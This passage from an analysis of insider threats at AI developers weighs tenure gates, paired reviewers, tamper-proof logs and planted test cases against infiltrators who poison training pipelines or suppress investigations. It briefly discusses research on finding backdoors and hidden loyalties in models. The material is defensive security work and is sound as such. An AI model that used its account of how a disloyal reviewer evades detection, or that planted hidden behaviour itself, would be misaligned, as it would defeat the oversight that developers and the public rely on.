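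Observed work is more useful for training pipelines than for weights, because the harm would be in the work itself. A reviewer who studies an engineer's data might find poisoned documents in it. However, the reviewer has to examine each new change, because a good record is weak evidence that the next change is safe. Access should still expire when someone changes teams, but expiry is less important for the pipeline because a saboteur may need only a few minutes of access.

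### Oversight roles

Companies usually give oversight roles to experienced people, because someone who knows what normal work looks like is more likely to notice when something is wrong. A patient insider can therefore get such a role in the ordinary way, by doing her job well, staying while many of her colleagues leave and accepting a promotion.

An infiltrator who gains an oversight role can hide other people's wrongdoing as well as her own. In the worked example, a 5% monthly detection rate left 29% of infiltrators undetected after 24 months. If an infiltrator on the security team suppressed half of those detections, about 54% would remain. A time gate depends on the people who monitor employees during the waiting period, so one disloyal monitor can weaken it for everyone who joins later.

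Executives may be even harder to oversee. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. They also see a risk in junior engineers, who work directly on training and attract less attention.

A waiting period would barely restrain executives. Founders have already served longer than anyone else, and a company that hires an executive from outside usually wants them to make decisions immediately. 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI's first chief revenue officer announced her departure after about eight months in the post. A 24-month gate would have been about three times as long as her tenure. She worked in sales, but the same problem would arise with a new head of security.

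Departures can also give more power to those who remain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took on more responsibilities as other executives left. There is no suggestion that he has misused this power. But when one person takes over several departments, fewer senior colleagues may be able to refuse that person's requests.

#### Who reviews the reviewers

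A company can have reviewers check each other, provided that they can't choose their own cases. Suppose it has eight investigators, one of them an infiltrator, and assigns each case to one of them at random. She has a 1-in-8 chance of getting the case about her accomplice, which she could then quietly close. If the company assigns two investigators to each case, her chance rises to 1 in 4, so she is more likely to learn about the investigation and warn her accomplice. But she can no longer quietly close the case, because an honest colleague will see the same evidence. The second investigator is probably worth the loss of secrecy, except in the most sensitive cases.

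This does not work if the whole team is compromised or afraid of the person under investigation. On Wikipedia, several people who could have acted against the administrator Law apparently knew he was a sockpuppet and kept quiet. The Wikimedia Foundation was better placed to act against editors of the Persian Wikipedia because it did not depend on local volunteers.

AI developers have boards that could commission a similar outside review. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and is intended to be independent, with no financial interest in the company. An entity belonging to the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees support them. Because a board does not read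 access logs itself, it would have to appoint investigators who could see them and did not report to the executives they were investigating.

Reviewers need records that the people under review cannot change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, and storage that lets people add data but not alter it. A company could also keep a copy of the records with an outside organisation, in case a senior insider controls the company's systems.

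For oversight roles, the evidence best supports these protected logs and a second reviewer whom the first cannot choose. The roles could also expire after a fixed term, when a successor takes over any open cases and may notice that something is missing. An investigator who moves to a team she used to monitor should lose access to its case files on the same day.

A company can also test reviewers by planting a few violations for them to find. An infiltrator who can't tell the planted cases from real ones has to report both, but she would recognise her accomplice's case, so these tests are better at catching careless reviewers than disloyal ones. The company would learn even less from extra years of ordinary service, because she could handle every case properly except her accomplice's.

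### What a two-year rule would cost

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if none of the 940 had left, a rule requiring two years' service for everyone would have excluded at least 82% of the staff on that later date, or about 4,360 people. If a fifth of the 940 had left, it would have excluded about 86%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because anyone hired in the last three months of 2024 would also have had less than two years' service.

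A tenure rule would concentrate power in the people who joined early. They would control the weights, approve each other's requests and investigate each other. People who worked together at a small company often know each other well, which may help them notice when a colleague changes but also makes them less independent as second approvers. At Anthropic, the founders will already have a majority of the votes on most matters, and a tenure rule would also give them and their earliest colleagues more control over the technology.

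Some of the lost work would be safety work. Suppose a developer hires 50 researchers a year to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in its models. With a 24-month gate on the weights, 100 researchers would be waiting for access at any time. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that it may reveal loyalties that their own techniques missed. A gate that protects the weights could therefore make it harder to find sabotage in the pipeline.

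The loss might be smaller than it sounds. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that examine a model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only text. Researchers can also develop many methods on publicly available models, as they did with Meta's Llama. But they would eventually need to test the developer's newest model, and a newcomer with the right skills might be the best person to do it.

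Companies may also refuse to adopt slow or restrictive controls. Thiergart said that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that strict compartmentalization would reduce its productivity too much. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how new controls would affect their work, and warns that proposals that ignore this burden will lead to further inaction. Employees would probably accept needing a second person's approval more readily than waiting two years for files they need.

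A two-year rule would be much less of a burden if it covered only a few posts. For SL3, RAND recommends that at most 50 people work directly with the weights, less than 1% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could choose them from up to 940 long-serving employees, although some of the best candidates might be newer.

Even for these 50 posts, the worked example implies that the wait would help only if the company caught infiltrators faster than honest staff left.
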